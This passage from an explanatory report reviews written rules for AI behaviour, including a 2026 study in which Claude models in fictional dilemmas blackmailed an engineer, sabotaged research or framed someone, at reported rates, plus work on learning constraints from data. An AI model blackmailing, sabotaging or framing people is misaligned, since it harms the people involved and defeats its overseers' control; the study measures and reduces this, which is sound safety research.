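Developers have also published much longer specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, so a user cannot override the company's basic rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains considerations for the model to weigh against each other, like the terms in a reward function. It also contains a short list of hard constraints, such as not helping anyone make biological weapons, that no other consideration can outweigh. The model still has to recognise when a request falls under a hard constraint, even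 if the request is a chemistry question that doesn't mention a weapon.

### Do models follow written rules in new situations?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well different kinds of training carry over to situations outside the training data. They placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

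The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Many rules would explain an example of good behaviour that comes without a reason, just as many would explain a driver's detour. Refusing to blackmail an engineer, for example, fits both a general rule against coercion and a rule about one kind of email.

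In another set of examples, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. These examples were less similar to the tests, but training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas with reasons. It also led to better results in a separate, broader audit, where training on near-copies of the tests without good reasons did not reduce misbehaviour.

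To prepare the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The trained model misbehaved in about 1 per cent of tests with the rewriting step and 19 per cent without it. The experiment did not include rewriting without the constitution, so some of the difference may come from second drafts being better in general.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution does not directly discuss such scenarios and the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

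This is good evidence that a model can apply written principles to cases not listed in them. It is not evidence of reliable obedience, because the model blackmailed people in 19 per cent of tests and so had not adopted a constraint against blackmail. Because the training combined documents and stories, it is also hard to tell how much the constitution itself contributed. Later Claude models, trained with these and other methods, scored zero on the same tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

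The study also gives reason for caution about learned rewards. When the researchers used their existing preference model to select the good examples, it worked even less well than the first method. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas.

### Inferring a written rule from data

If people's choices follow unwritten rules, a language model might be able to write them down. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of human comparisons and has a language model propose principles that could explain the choices. The method groups similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best as a short, readable list. It then tests whether a model that sees only this list makes the same choices as the raters. Success does not prove that the raters had these principles in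 mind, because different lists can predict the same choices.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, aim to learn written safety constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. Their experiment is much simpler than the title suggests. An agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms, described in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)", and must avoid one dangerous room, and later two. In the basic version, the learned constraint is a table of 100 numbers, one for each room and direction, and no version produces a written rule.

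In a version that used a small language model, DistilBERT, the agent with the learned constraint never entered a dangerous room, but it reached the goal without a violation in only 20 per cent of episodes. An agent with a hand-coded constraint did so in 90 per cent, with an average of 0.08 violations per episode before the second danger appeared and 0.04 afterwards. The learned constraint seems to have prevented violations by stopping the agent from doing much at all. Chua and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it does not show that the method can recover a rule people would find hard to write.

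### What writing the rule leaves open

A written rule is easier to inspect and amend than a set of labels. If an operator decides that the delivery car should also leave room for horses, they can state the change in one new sentence, whereas a constraint model might need new recordings of drivers passing horses. The change may still require retraining, because editing the document does not update a preference model that learned from the old text.

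Vague terms are harder to fix. "Leave cyclists plenty of room" does not specify a distance, and "leave 1.5 metres" may be too little when a lorry passes at 80 km/h. Rules can also conflict. On a narrow road, a driver may have to cross a solid line to leave a cyclist enough room, and a specification that forbids both crossing the line and passing closely does not settle which rule matters more. The designer can rank the rules, but a later conflict may involve a rule left out of the ranking.

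Demonstrations can still supply constraints that nobody has written down, such as the limits that power network operators keep to out of habit, and written rules can override bad habits. For example, a designer could write that a self-driving car must leave cyclists enough room, learn the usual distance at each speed from recordings of careful drivers, and add a legal minimum of, say, 1.5 metres. If the recorded drivers leave only 1.2 metres in town, the car must still leave 1.5 metres. If they leave 2.5 metres on a fast road, the car learns to leave more room than the legal minimum requires.
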